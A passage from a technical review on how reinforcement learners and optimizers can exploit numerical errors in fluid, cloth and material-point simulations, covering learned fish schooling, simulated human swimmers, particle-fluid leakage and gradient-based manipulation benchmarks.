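A more radical remedy is to use the surrogate only to speed up a full solver. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026), a network predicts the whole flow around a shape, and a conventional solver starts from this prediction and continues until the flow satisfies the equations. A poor prediction then mostly lengthens the computation, because the final drag comes from the solver. The researchers tested the method on airfoils from the paths of earlier optimizations, where a surrogate is most likely to fail. For an airfoil with two possible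 flows, though, the network's prediction could determine which one the solver finds, so the Mach sweep would still be necessary.

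## Training swimmers in simulations that solve the flow

An airfoil search needs one flow solution for each shape and flight condition, but a search for a swimming controller needs a new one at every moment of every trial, because each movement changes the water that the next movement meets. Researchers have trained simulated fish this way since at least 2014. In their best-known result, a fish saves energy by steering into another fish's wake, which can't happen in a stateless model. Solving the flow removes the biggest error of stateless models, but each trial takes much more computation, and a search can still exploit the smaller errors that remain.

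### One step of the simulation

The two-jointed swimmer in *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* is a good example of how the coupling works. Each time step has four stages:

1. The program adds up the water's pressure and friction over the body's surface, which gives a total force and a turning moment.
2. The controller chooses an angular acceleration for each joint, and the program bends the body accordingly, within limits on angle and speed.
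3. Newton's laws turn the force and moment into a new position and heading for the whole body.
4. The program redraws the body on the grid and advances the water by one step, making the water at the body's surface move with it.

The controller never sets the swimmer's position or heading directly.

The third stage is less simple than it looks. The force from the water includes the resistance of the added mass, $-m_a a_n$, where $a_n$ is the acceleration at the previous step. If the program just divides the total force by the body's mass $m$, it gets

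$$a_{n+1}=\frac{F_0-m_a a_n}{m}$$

where $F_0$ is the rest of the force. Any error in the acceleration then changes sign and grows by a factor of $m_a/m$ at each step. For a neutrally buoyant fish moving sideways in two dimensions, that factor is roughly its length divided by its width, so a fish ten times as long as it is wide would be thrown about violently within a few steps. The usual cure is to add an estimate of the missing term to both sides:

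$$a_{n+1}=\frac{F_n+m_a a_n}{m+m_a}$$

Here $F_n$ is the total force from the water. The old acceleration cancels, leaving $F_0/(m+m_a)$. When the acceleration is steady, the formula reduces to Newton's second law, so the correction stabilizes the calculation without changing the physics.

### Attaching a learner

The solver computes the velocity of the water in every cell, but the controller usually receives only what a fish or robot could plausibly sense. In *Enhancing Efficiency and Propulsion in Bio-mimetic Robotic Fish* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a three-link fish senses the angles and speeds of its links, its sideways position and the pressure at 13 points on its surface. The pressure sensors imitate the lateral line, the organ fish use to sense nearby flow. At each step, the controller changes the three angles and the sideways position. Its reward rises with the forward push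 and falls with the energy used. A single set of readings reveals little about passing vortices, so the controller also receives a short history of earlier readings.

### Schools made of vortex pairs

Much of the early work came from Petros Koumoutsakos's group at ETH Zürich. *Reinforcement Learning and Wavelet Adapted Vortex Methods for Simulations of Self-propelled Swimmers* (Koumoutsakos, Hejazialhosseini and Gazzola, 2014) combined a learning algorithm with a solver that tracks the flow through its vorticity, or local spin. Simulating hundreds of fish in that much detail was not feasible, so *Learning to school in the presence of hydrodynamic interactions* (Gazzola, Tchieu and colleagues, 2015) replaced each fish with a pair of counter-rotating vortices in a fluid without viscosity.

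Each swimmer could choose among three speeds or turn left or right. It sensed only the distance and direction to its assigned place in the school, each sorted into 30 bins, so its policy was a table of 900 situations and five actions. It was rewarded for staying close to that place with little manoeuvring. Sixteen swimmers with fixed strokes drifted apart when they started in a diamond pattern and collided when they started in a square, whereas trained swimmers held both formations.

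Gazzola and colleagues also tried standard rules for simulated schools, in which each animal avoids close neighbours, aligns with those further away and approaches the most distant. Adding the moving water increased collisions by 40% under one version of the rules and by 700% under another. (They did not try every setting of the rules, so other settings might work.)

An evolutionary search then looked for the formation that needed the least effort. It packed the swimmers closely one behind another and spread these lines as far apart as it could. The model's equations suggest why. Directly ahead of and behind a vortex pair, the water moves forward, and its speed relative to the pair's own speed is

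$$\frac{u}{U}=\frac{1}{(d/\ell)^2+\tfrac14}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the pair and $\ell$ the gap between its two vortices. A neighbour three gaps away therefore adds 11% to a swimmer's speed for free. Beside the pair the water moves backward, which is a reason to keep the lines apart.

A real tail makes thrust by sending water backward. In *Rather than drafting, vortex capture dictates efficiency in three-hydrofoil schools*, Ormonde, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured jets up to 20% faster than the oncoming stream behind foils flapping in a water channel. A follower in such a jet has to swim against it. Gazzola and colleagues acknowledge that their swimmers shed no vortices, and present the model as a tool for qualitative questions. The push from the swimmer in front is probably in large part an artefact of the missing vortices, so the evolved formation is plausibly an exploit. Swimming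 in line can still save energy in real water, but by a different mechanism.

### A fish that learned to use a wake

Novati, Verma and colleagues (2016), in *Synchronised Swimming of Two Fish*, solved the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations around two zebrafish-like swimmers. The Reynolds number, defined as $L^2/(T\nu)$, was 5,000, where $L$ is the body length, $T$ the duration of a tail beat and $\nu$ the kinematic viscosity. The leader swam with a steady beat that sent a wave of bending from head to tail. When the follower used the same fixed beat, entering the wake raised its top speed by 9.5% in one trial and cut its speed by up to 9.1% in another, depending on where it started and the timing of its beat. In both trials it was pushed sideways and left the wake within about four to six beats.

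The researchers then let the follower learn. Twice per beat, it can increase or reduce the bend of its body, and the change travels down the body with the wave. It senses its position and angle relative to the leader, the phase of its own beat and its last two actions. Its reward depends only on its sideways distance $\Delta y$ from the leader's path:

$$R=1-\frac{|\Delta y|}{0.5L}$$

The trial ended with a reward of −1 if the follower strayed too far. After about 100,000 actions, the follower had learned to stay behind the leader. Over 40 tail beats, it used 29.3% less energy per unit of distance than a fish swimming alone. It used 36.6% less power to bend its body, while the power it used for thrust hardly changed.

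The energy saving is more credible because the reward didn't include energy, so training didn't favor movements that exploited errors in the energy calculation. But the follower also tended to bend less than the lone fish, so part of the saving could have come from a gentler stroke.

Verma, Novati and Koumoutsakos (2018), in *Efficient collective swimming by harnessing vortices through deep reinforcement learning*, took this further. Besides the earlier reward for staying in line, they tried one for swimming efficiency alone:

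$$R_\eta=\frac{P_{\text{thrust}}}{P_{\text{thrust}}+\max(P_{\text{def}},0)}$$

$P_{\text{thrust}}$ is thrust times speed, and $P_{\text{def}}$ is the power needed to bend the body against the water. The follower could leave the wake. Its network had a built-in memory because past observations help predict how the flow will change, as *A review on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (2019) explains.

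The follower learned to stay in the wake. In the slides *Harnessing Wake Vortices for Efficient Collective Swimming via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Verma compares it with a lone fish that makes the same movements in undisturbed water, so a gentler stroke can't explain the differences between them. The follower was 32% more efficient and 11% faster, and it used 36% less energy per unit of distance. The speed gain matters because the efficiency reward alone could have favoured a fish that barely bends and lets the water carry it.

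The follower saves energy by timing its head movements to match the sideways flow in the wake. As a vortex from the leader passes along the follower's body, it lifts the boundary layer and creates a second vortex. The fast flow there lowers the pressure, which produces suction on the body. When the suction pulls in the direction the body is already bending, the muscles do less work.

In the slides, the two-dimensional follower stays in line with the leader. Ulmer (2018), writing for the Swiss supercomputing centre that ran the simulations, says the most efficient position is offset from the leader's direction of travel. There the follower meets a vortex with its head, splits it and guides the fragments down its body. *Efficient collective swimming by harnessing vortices through deep reinforcement learning* reports that swimming behind a leader doesn't always save energy. The useful position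 evidently depends on the details of the wake.

### What the training cost

Verma's slides give the computing time for ten tail beats, in hours on a single processor core:

| Simulation | Finest grid | Core-hours for ten beats |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional, for training | 2,048 × 2,048 | 36 |
| Two-dimensional, final runs | 8,192 × 8,192 | 96 |
| Three-dimensional, final runs | 6,144 × 3,072 × 768 | 37,000 |

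Each training run took about 150,000 tail beats and 540,000 core-hours (about 62 years on one core), even on the coarser two-dimensional grid. The same number of beats would take 555 million core-hours at full three-dimensional resolution. The team estimated that training on a coarser three-dimensional grid would take 1.2 million core-hours.

Graphics processors and looser accuracy requirements have since greatly reduced the computing time needed; FishGym's training runs, for example, take ten hours. However, *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026) still cites a lack of efficient simulation platforms as the reason for training on a simplified model.

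### Why a stateless model can't reproduce this

The follower in FishGym's still-fluid comparison had no wake to use, and neither would a follower here. It would swim as efficiently two body lengths behind the leader as on the other side of the pool, so a reward for efficiency would not favor any position.

Adding a force that depends on the leader's current position wouldn't solve this. If both fish advance half a body length per beat and the follower is two lengths behind, the follower meets water that the leader disturbed four beats ago. To predict the force, the model has to store what the leader did then and track what has happened to the vortices since, so it can't be stateless.

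Even a moving fluid can lack this memory. Jiao, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to swim in potential flow*, trained a three-link fish in an ideal fluid with added mass but no viscosity or shed vortices. The water's motion depends only on what the body is doing at that moment. The model conserves momentum, and the fish learned to swim in a chosen direction and reach targets. However, the fish leaves no wake for a second fish to use.

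### Three dimensions and real water

For the three-dimensional simulations, Verma and colleagues converted the learned strategy into a rule instead of repeating the learning. The rule places the follower where its motion best matches the flow, and a conventional feedback controller holds it there. The follower's efficiency rose by 11.6%, and its energy use per unit of distance fell by 5.3%. With two followers behind one leader, each follower's efficiency rose by about 11%.

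These simulated savings are much smaller than the 32% and 36% in two dimensions. Some of the difference is probably due to the flow, since three-dimensional vortices form rings that stretch, tilt and break up, and some may be due to the simpler controller. The slides don't separate the two effects, so the two-dimensional figures are best treated as optimistic.

An experiment by Ormonde and colleagues supports the mechanism in real water. They placed two flapping foils side by side and moved a third to different positions behind them, at a Reynolds number of 8,450. In the best arrangements, the three foils together produced 58% more thrust than isolated foils and were up to 24% more efficient. The follower did best directly in a leader's vortex wake, even though the average flow against it was faster there. The slower water between the two wakes gave no benefit, contrary to an older theory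 that fish save energy by swimming there.

The foils were mounted on rods and flapped in a fixed rhythm, so the experiment did not test whether a free fish could learn to hold the position. The sideways forces suggest that compact formations may need active control, which is consistent with Novati and colleagues' untrained follower drifting out of the wake. Ormonde and colleagues saw the vortices stay intact for at least three chord lengths behind the leaders, but they cite three-dimensional simulations of endless schools in which the wakes broke down and the vortex benefits disappeared. In *Mapping spatial patterns to energetic benefits in groups of flow-coupled swimmers*, fish swimming in a line save energy only up to a certain number of fish, beyond which the line breaks up.

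Experiments with live fish also confirm that they can benefit from disturbed water, but not that they save as much energy as the simulated follower. Novati and colleagues cite experiments in which trout behind an obstacle slalomed between the vortices with less muscle activity, and others in which fish at the back of a school beat their tails more slowly than those at the front. *A numerical study of fish adaption behaviors in complex environments* describes a simulated fish that likewise learned to hold its position in a vortex street and save energy.

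### Simulated humans in five kinds of water

Simulated humans are harder to train than these fish because they have more joints and swim at the surface. The swimmer in *SWIM*, described earlier, by Wang and colleagues, has 36 controllable joint angles. The policy starts from one recorded example of each of the four competitive strokes and learns to adjust the stroke's rhythm and joint angles. It receives the swimmer's pose, four waypoints ahead, the water's total force and torque on the body, and a compressed description of the forces on 13 body parts. It is rewarded for approaching the goal on a straight course without rolling the body too far or jerking the joints.

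Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of policy with several fluid models and tested the trained policies on new goals, paths and currents. A swimmer succeeded if it finished within 20 centimetres of its target.

| Fluid used in training | Samples used | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Their coarse particle fluid | 10 million | 63.9% |
| MuJoCo's inertia model | 10 million | 1.8% |
| OceanSim, built for underwater robots | 10 million | 0% |
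| Neural network trained to imitate a fluid | about 540,000 | 0% |
| High-resolution particle fluid | about 49,000 | 0% |

The last two models were too slow to generate 10 million samples, so they got the same training time as the coarse fluid. The sample counts are calculated from the speeds Wang and colleagues report. The learner in the high-resolution fluid had only 49,000 samples, about half a percent of 10 million. Its result of zero shows how little a learner can do with so few samples and is not evidence that the fluid model is inaccurate.

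Swimmers trained in MuJoCo and OceanSim had plenty of samples, so their failure has more to do with the simulated forces. Wang and colleagues note that MuJoCo doesn't model the moving surface between water and air. Swimmers trained in it made 64% of the required progress on average, compared with 86% for those trained in the coarse fluid. The MuJoCo swimmers also exceeded the permitted range of roll by 25 degrees on average, and about 42% of their trials ended early because they rolled too far or left the pool.

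The test also favoured controllers trained in the coarse fluid, because every controller had to swim in it. The 1.8% figure measures transfer from MuJoCo to another approximate fluid. It is good evidence that the strokes learned in MuJoCo depend on the fluid model, but not of how any of the swimmers would do in a real pool.

Solving the flow didn't guarantee natural strokes either. Two established imitation methods, trained in the same coarse fluid, produced swimmers that flapped their arms like birds. One of them still succeeded 36.8% of the time, the best result after *SWIM*. It is unclear whether this flapping would propel a person or exploits the coarse particles. Replaying the motion in the high-resolution fluid could help answer this, and would take only seconds of simulated swimming rather than millions of samples.

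### What a search can still exploit

Two-dimensional flow is the most obvious weakness. A fin in two dimensions behaves as if it extended infinitely far up and down, so water can't escape over its top or under its bottom edge. A stroke that relies on trapping water will therefore work better in the simulation than it would in three dimensions. Two-dimensional training can still be a useful start. In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control*, an AI system wrote controllers as readable code. Its three-dimensional searches did better when they started from a controller developed in two dimensions than from a minimal one. But the system kept revising the code in three dimensions, so the result doesn't show that a two-dimensional controller works there unchanged.

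Resolution is easier to check. Verma and colleagues trained on a coarse grid and made their final runs on one four times finer in each direction, so the follower's advantage is unlikely to be an artefact of the coarse grid. The two-jointed swimmer is simulated in two dimensions, with only 64 cells along its body. At its nominal Reynolds number of 1,000, the standard flat-plate estimate, $5L/\sqrt{Re}$, gives a boundary layer about a sixth of a body length thick at the tail, or ten cells. A tenth of the way back from the head, the layer is only about three cells thick.

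Prescribing a simulated swimmer's motion can add an outside force that is easy to miss. Cui and colleagues fix their fish's forward position in a steady stream and let the controller set its sideways position directly. A free fish can't do this, because any sideways push has to come from the water. Their formula for power includes the work done by the sideways force, but a gait that relies on that force might still fail when the fish swims freely.

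In the published equations for the two-jointed swimmer, only the water's moment can turn the head. When a real fish swings its tail to the left, its head recoils the other way, and it would do so even without water. The program corrects for the shift in the body's centre but not for this rotation, so the head doesn't recoil. In empty space, the error would cancel over a full beat if the stroke were symmetrical, but a lopsided stroke could leave a real body turned. In water, the error could give the tail a firmer base to push from than a real fish has. How much this affects the swimmer's speed or turning is unknown.

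Controllers can also exploit the energy score. Cui and colleagues allow the energy used in a step to be negative, which adds to the reward when the water drives the joints. That is appropriate only for a robot that can recover the energy. Novati and colleagues avoid the problem by counting negative power as zero. Cui and colleagues also limit extreme values and compress the energy penalty with a logarithm, because their solver sometimes returns invalid numbers. With the logarithm, using 2,000 units of energy in one step and none in the next is penalized 21% less than using 1,000 in each, however accurate the solver is. They compress the reward for forward push in the same way, which works against such bursts.

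The edges of the simulated water can also affect what a swimmer learns. In *Deep reinforcement learning based navigation of a jellyfish-like swimmer* (2025), a jellyfish trained on two-dimensional flow data learned to use the way a nearby wall deflects it. That is a legitimate strategy if the wall is real, but a learner could use the edge of the computational box in the same way. Wang and colleagues trained their simulated human swimmers in a pool 1.8 metres wide and 0.6 metres deep. They tested them in much wider pools, so the strokes don't depend on the side walls. But all the pools had the same depth, and the nearby floor could affect the forces on a swimmer's arms and legs. A grid that travels with the swimmer discards the wake that leaves the grid, so a fish that turns back would find calm water where its vortices should be.

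A policy can specialize too narrowly even when the simulation solves the flow perfectly. The two-jointed swimmer had to reach a target in the wake of four cylinders. Five neural-network policies all succeeded in the setting they were trained in but failed in all 12 variations of it, including one in which the current was only 11% faster. Five of the code controllers, also developed in the original setting, succeeded in 52 of 60 such tests. The equations and grid stayed the same, so the networks had learned one particular flow rather than an exploit of the solver.

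### From the solver to a robot

Training under varied conditions is the usual remedy, and it has worked on a physical robot. *Egocentric Station Holding of Robotic Fish in Unknown Turbulent Background Flow* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 54-centimetre robotic fish with three motors that has to reach a position and stay there in an unknown, turbulent current. The researchers trained the policy in a lattice Boltzmann solver calibrated with a small amount of data from their tank, and randomly varied the simulation during training. The policy then ran on the robot without further training.

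The robot had no flow sensors and used only measurements taken from its own point of view. Its controller succeeded more often than existing control methods, got the robot into position sooner and held it there more accurately. This is the strongest evidence so far that a controller trained in solved flow can work in real water. The training didn't require a highly accurate solver, since Lin and colleagues deliberately gave up some accuracy for speed.

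A controller that constantly corrects its position can tolerate moderate errors in the forces, as the simulated fruit fly's did. Such corrections don't protect an estimated energy saving of 10 or 30%, because errors in the forces directly affect the estimate. Robotic fish can already hold the kind of formation needed to test such a saving, by sensing pressure, as *Leader-follower formation enabled by pressure sensing in free-swimming undulatory robotic fish* (2025) shows. A direct test of Verma and colleagues' result would compare the power a follower's motors draw in formation with the power they draw when it repeats the same movements alone.

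## Optimizing soft bodies and manipulation in particle simulations

Programs usually represent dough under a rolling pin, water pouring from a cup and a towel in a gripper as particles, because all three change shape too much for a fixed mesh to follow easily. The common approaches are smoothed-particle fluids, position-based methods and the material point method. Each has well-documented errors, but nobody seems to have published a clear case of a search exploiting one. Much of the danger described here is therefore a prediction from how the methods work.

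### Water made of particles

In smoothed-particle hydrodynamics, every particle carries a fixed mass of fluid. One time step has four stages:

1. The program estimates the density at each particle by adding up the mass of its neighbours, with nearer ones counting more: $\rho_i=\sum_j m_j W(|x_i-x_j|)$.
2. It converts density into pressure, often with $p_i=c^2(\rho_i-\rho_0)$. Here $\rho_0$ is the fluid's normal density and $c$ is the speed of sound in the simulated fluid.
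3. It pushes particles from high pressure toward low, and adds gravity and usually viscosity.
4. It moves each particle at its new velocity.

Pressure rises only once the particles have crowded together, so the fluid has to shrink before it can push back. A fin moving at speed $v$ raises the pressure in front of it by about $\tfrac12\rho v^2$, which compresses the fluid by

$$\frac{\Delta\rho}{\rho}\approx\frac12\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^2$$

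Sound travels through real water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a fin moving at 1 metre per second compresses the water by only two parts in ten million. But a simulation becomes unstable if sound crosses more than about one particle spacing per step. With a spacing of one centimetre, the real speed of sound would require steps shorter than 7 microseconds. Lowering the simulated speed of sound to 10 metres per second allows steps of nearly a millisecond, and the fin then compresses the water by 0.5%. Lowering it to 2 metres per second raises the compression to 12.5%, and the fin loses a good part of its push. Lee and colleagues attributed a simulated eel's slow progress in Genesis's particle fluid to poor conservation of volume.

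Particles can also pass through walls. A program typically checks for contact once per step, so it may miss a particle that travels further than the wall's thickness in one step. With one-millisecond steps, a particle moving faster than 1 metre per second can cross a 1-millimetre wall.

### The same swimmers in three environments

Johnson and colleagues compared a particle fluid with a drag formula by running the same swimmers in both. They designed the bodies and controllers by hand instead of searching for them, although they built the system with evolution in mind.

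Their main swimmer is an equilateral triangle with sides 2 metres long. Each side consists of two rigid plates that slide past each other, so it can lengthen and shorten while staying flat. Springs drive the left and right sides in a sine wave, and the back side is passive. Two sensors at the back corners measure the distance to a chemical source, and their readings shift the timing of the two sides to steer the swimmer. One version swims to the source and keeps circling back, another stops there, and a third swims away. The second body is jet-propelled. Its three slender triangles, hinged together at the nose, open and close two chambers of water.

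The drag environment uses the quadratic drag formula of Sfakiotakis and Tsakiris. The tank is a two-dimensional square 20 metres across, filled with particles from Google's physics library LiquidFun. The "particle cloud" saves computing time by keeping particles only in a square region that follows the swimmer. Simulating 90 seconds took about 11 minutes in the tank and 40 seconds in the cloud.

| | Drag formula | Particle tank | Particle cloud |
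|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle at 14.32 beats a second | turns but does not travel | travels and turns | travels and turns |
| Jet swimmer | does not travel | travels and turns | weak, uneven thrust and poor turns |

Under drag, neither swimmer travels, because its stroke is reciprocal and takes equal time in each direction. (The triangle's turning hardly depends on the fluid. It also turned with no fluid at all, much as a falling cat does.)

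In the tank, the triangle travelled at 14.32 beats a second but not at 1. The faster stroke concentrated moving particles behind the swimmer, while the slower one stirred them evenly on all sides. Johnson and colleagues compare this with Purcell's observation that reciprocal swimming works only at higher Reynolds numbers. (Their formula has the stroke advancing by 90 degrees a second, which would be one beat every four seconds. The quoted frequency corresponds to 90 radians a second.)

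The comparison with Purcell is weaker than it looks. Their fluid has no viscosity term, so any friction comes from the way particles collide, and nobody has measured its Reynolds number. Compression may matter more. At 14.32 beats a second, the length of a driven side changes at up to 45 metres per second, compared with 3 at one beat a second. LiquidFun calculates the pressure $h_i$ on a particle from its overlap with its neighbours:

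$$h_i=\max\!\Big(0,\;\eta\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}-w_0\Big)\Big),\qquad w_{ij}=1-\frac{d_{ij}}{D}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two particles, $D$ their diameter, $\eta$ the stiffness of the fluid and $w_0$ the overlap at which pressure begins. The pressure can't fall below zero, so this fluid can only push. The pressure of the surrounding water and air keeps real water against a retreating surface. In the cloud, the expanding triangle threw particles outward, and they returned too slowly to stay in contact with it as it contracted.

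A face that pushes on fluid when it moves one way and leaves a gap when it moves the other way gets unequal forces from a symmetric stroke, which could produce thrust that real water would not supply. How much this contributed to the triangle's progress in the tank is unknown, and rerunning the stroke with a larger $\eta$ would be a good way to find out. The tank result shows that the drag formula can rule out a gait that a moving fluid allows, but it is poor evidence that the gait would work in water.

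### What went wrong in the moving cloud

A search for speed could easily have exploited a flaw in the particle cloud. A weak inward force at the cloud's boundary keeps the particles together, and the boundary moves with the swimmer. As it moves, it drags particles along, creating a current in the swimmer's direction of travel. The current pushes the swimmer, which moves the boundary further. The effect was most noticeable when the swimmer drifted passively, so a creature scored on distance might have gained from a single push with no further effort.

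Johnson and colleagues countered this with an opposing current. At every step, the program deletes a random particle and creates a new one outside an edge of the cloud that the swimmer is moving toward. The boundary force then drives the new particle inward, against the swimmer. They argue that this makes the cloud harder to swim in than the tank, so most swimmers that succeed in the cloud should also succeed in the tank. However, they accept that some could depend on effects found only in the cloud.

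The countermeasure had side effects. New particles arrived at a constant rate, however fast the swimmer moved, and the currents pulled many paths toward lines parallel or diagonal to the axes. The version that stops at the source still behaved similarly in the cloud and the tank over 40 runs in each, except in one cloud run, when it circled the source without reaching it. This version steers constantly, which may have hidden some of the difference between the cloud and the tank.

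Low pressure was harder to fix. In the tank, the researchers raised the pressure by overlapping two groups of particles, and they held the swimmer still for the first 0.7 seconds while the fluid settled. In the cloud, they squeezed the particles into about half their original area. That was enough for the triangle but not for the jet swimmer, whose chambers didn't always fill before they closed. The cloud's momentum could also push the jet swimmer off course during turns. The researchers then replaced the loose cloud with a small walled tank that travels with the swimmer, removing particles at the back and adding them at the front. Preliminary results suggested that this tank would support both bodies.

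They also saw particles tunnel through the triangle's plates, usually from the inside out, after the contracting body had compressed them. The particles escaped with a lot of energy, which might have given the body thrust, but the researchers did not measure this. They report that letting the triangle's cavity fill with particles had no noticeable effect on its behaviour.

### Position-based methods

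Programs for cloth and rope often correct positions directly instead of calculating forces. *SoftGym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Nvidia's FleX simulator does this. Springs connect each particle of a cloth to its eight neighbours. The program first moves each particle as if nothing held it, then shifts the particles until they satisfy constraints such as the length of each spring. For water, a constraint keeps the density constant. Position-based methods calculate a particle's new velocity by dividing the distance it moved by the time step.

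The program usually corrects the constraints one after another and repeats the whole round a fixed number of times. In the original form of the method, how stiff the material is depends on how many rounds the program runs. Suppose a weight hangs from a fixed point by one spring, and each round removes a fraction $k$ of the stretch. After $n$ rounds, a fraction $(1-k)^n$ remains. Gravity adds $g\,\Delta t^2$ of new stretch in every step, so the weight comes to rest with a stretch of

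$$s=g\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{(1-k)^n}{1-(1-k)^n}$$

With $k=0.1$ and time steps of 0.01 seconds, the spring stretches by 1.4 millimetres with 5 rounds and by 0.14 millimetres with 20. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore makes the material ten times stiffer without any change to its settings. Halving the time step makes it four times stiffer. A later version, XPBD, largely removes this dependence if it runs enough rounds, but programs often stop early to save time.

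A robot that learns to fold such a cloth could come to rely on stretching a corner to reach its target, and would then miss the target with real cotton. Changing the number of rounds after training could cause a similar failure inside the simulator. Both failures are predictions from the method, and Lin and colleagues report neither.

### The material point method

The material point method stores the material on particles but computes its motion on a background grid, which it clears after every step. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMAC*, set out the usual loop:

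1. The program calculates the stress in each particle from its deformation, then spreads the particle's mass and momentum over the 27 nearest grid nodes.
2. At each node, it divides momentum by mass to get a velocity, and corrects that velocity near floors, walls and tools.
3. It gives each particle a weighted average of the velocities at its nodes, moves the particle and updates its deformation.

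Two bodies that share a node also share its velocity, even if they haven't touched. Tupek, Koester and Mosby (2021), in *A momentum preserving frictional contact algorithm based on affine particle-in-cell grid transfers*, work through a simple case in one dimension. Two particles of equal mass approach each other symmetrically in a cell of width $h$. When the distance between them is $d$, one trip to the grid and back multiplies their relative velocity by

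$$\left(\frac{d}{h}\right)^2$$

When two particles are half a cell apart, their approach speed falls to a quarter in one transfer. They therefore tend to stop before they meet, at a distance proportional to the cell size, so a pile of simulated objects takes up more room than it should. The same factor applies when the particles move apart, so the grid also holds bodies together.

In Tupek and colleagues' simulations of two colliding blocks, a transfer that also carries the local velocity gradient almost completely closed the gap, but the blocks still stuck together. Adding a calculation that cancels any change pulling a surface outward let them bounce. Even then, objects stopped repelling each other under some conditions and sank into each other. The method uses the grid only for contact, and a finer grid is not always safer. If the cells are too small for the spacing of the surface points,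 two surfaces can pass through each other without ever sharing a cell.

Similar faults appear between soft material and a rigid tool. *Monolithic coupling of implicit material point method with finite element method* (2018) describes a way to join particle material to a conventional mesh. It reports small to moderate stickiness as surfaces separate, and the stickiness grows with the stiffness of the material. For a bouncing object, the correction needed a new setting whenever another parameter changed. *BFEMP* (2021) attributes both penetration and adhesion to the grid, which represents the tool's boundary only in a "smeared out" form.

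Liu and colleagues measured how often liquid leaks. They shook a round two-dimensional container of liquid for 1,100 frames and counted the particles outside it at the end. Halving the wall thickness made the leak much worse:

| Contact method | Particles outside, thicker wall | Particles outside, wall half as thick |
|---|---|---|
| Correct velocities at grid nodes | 449 | 5,998 |
| Push stray particles back with a spring | 12 | 1,512 |
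| Use a stiffer spring | 0 | 217 |
| Predict each particle's motion, then adjust the grid | 0 | 3 |

The stiffer spring also made particles rebound unnaturally from the wall. The last row is the paper's own method, which took about 5 to 20% longer to run than the others. Many pouring scores count only where the liquid ends up, so a search could raise its score by ramming a thin glass sideways to force water through its wall, though no study described here reports this.

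Material can also tear for numerical reasons. Under the usual scheme, two particles share no grid nodes once they are two to three cells apart, so no force passes directly between them. If they start half a cell apart, the material breaks when stretched to about four to six times its original length, regardless of its real strength. *SoftZoo* (2023), a benchmark for designing soft robots, lists automatic fracture among the method's advantages. This is useful for showing that something breaks, but a search that depends on dough separating or a rubber leg holding together shouldn't rely on when the simulated material breaks.

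### How a gradient leads to an artefact

Many of these simulators are differentiable, so they supply the derivatives that gradient-based optimization needs. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes programs that differentiate the calculation they actually ran from programs that differentiate the equation the calculation was meant to solve. The two gradients differ when, for example, a cloth solver stops early and leaves the cloth stretchier than it should be. The first kind of gradient includes this false stretch, so an optimizer can exploit it directly. The second kind describes a cloth that the program never simulated, so an optimizer that follows it may move in a direction that doesn't improve its score.

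A hypothetical example shows how grid sticking could lead to a bad grip. Two fingers have to raise a 100-gram lump of dough by 20 centimetres in a second. The score is the height of the lump minus a penalty for squeezing it. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each real finger has to press with about 1 newton to keep the lump from slipping.

Suppose the program puts the fingers and the dough on the same grid without any separate friction rule. By the formula above, each transfer removes a share $1-(d/h)^2$ of the difference in vertical speed between a finger and the dough beside it. Half of that goes into lifting the dough. The finger loses the other half, but its motor restores it. If the dough next to the fingers makes up a tenth of the lump, the grid supports the whole weight when the lump slips relative to the fingers at

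$$v_{\text{slip}}=\frac{20\,g\,\Delta t}{1-(d/h)^2}$$

With time steps of 0.0001 seconds and fingers that just touch the dough, the dough slips at 2 centimetres per second and rises 18 centimetres without any squeeze. It still rises more than 17 centimetres when there is a gap of half a cell between the fingers and the dough on each side.

The optimizer starts with a firm grip and calculates the gradient. Loosening the fingers reduces the penalty and hardly changes the dough's height, so the optimizer loosens them. The simulated dough does not fall when the force drops below 1 newton, and the optimizer continues until the force is zero. Real dough would stay on the table without any grip force. If the score also rewarded distance between the fingers and the dough, the optimizer would open a gap between them.

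Refining the grid might not reveal this. Halving the cells halves the share of the dough that lies next to the fingers, which doubles the slip, but a finer grid usually needs steps half as long, which cancels the change. A more direct check is to coat the simulated fingers in perfect grease by setting friction to zero. If the lump still rises, the grid is holding it. (The numbers assume the plainest kind of transfer and equal particle masses. Richer transfers would change them.)

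Contact that acts at a distance can be a nuisance, but it also provides a gradient that guides the finger toward the dough before they touch. With exact contact, that gradient would be zero.

### Benchmarks for soft materials

*ChainQueen* (2018) introduced the first fully differentiable simulator based on a fast form of the material point method. It calculates the gradient of a soft robot's score with respect to its controls and physical properties, so an optimizer can adjust the robot's shape, material and movement together. DiffTaichi (2020) is a more general tool that automatically generates the code for calculating such gradients.

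*PlasticineLab* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses DiffTaichi to build ten tasks in which rigid tools shape modelling clay. The simulated contact strength falls off smoothly with the distance $d$ from the tool, as $s=\min\{e^{-\alpha d},1\}$. The optimizer searches with this softened contact, but the final score comes from a simulation with hard contact, so a plan that depends on pulling clay from a distance should lose points.

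They compared searches that used softened and hard contact, along with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. A score of 1 is a perfect match with the target shape, and 0 is no better than the start:

| Task | PPO, 10,000 trials | Gradients with soft contact, 200 trials | Gradients with hard contact, 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Move* | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Wind a rope round a pillar | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
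| Carve a scribble with a pen | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| *Torus* | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The false contact helped during the search, and the solutions still worked without it. This is the best evidence here that an optimizer can use an artefact without coming to depend on it. But the evidence covers only the softened contact, because the final score uses the same grid and one-way coupling as the search. With this coupling, the tool moves the clay but the clay exerts no force on the tool. The tool therefore never stalls or bends, so an optimizer may choose a movement that a real arm is too weak to make. PlasticineLab also applies a friction rule at its grid nodes, so fingers that don't press on the clay shouldn't be able to lift it as they do in the constructed example.

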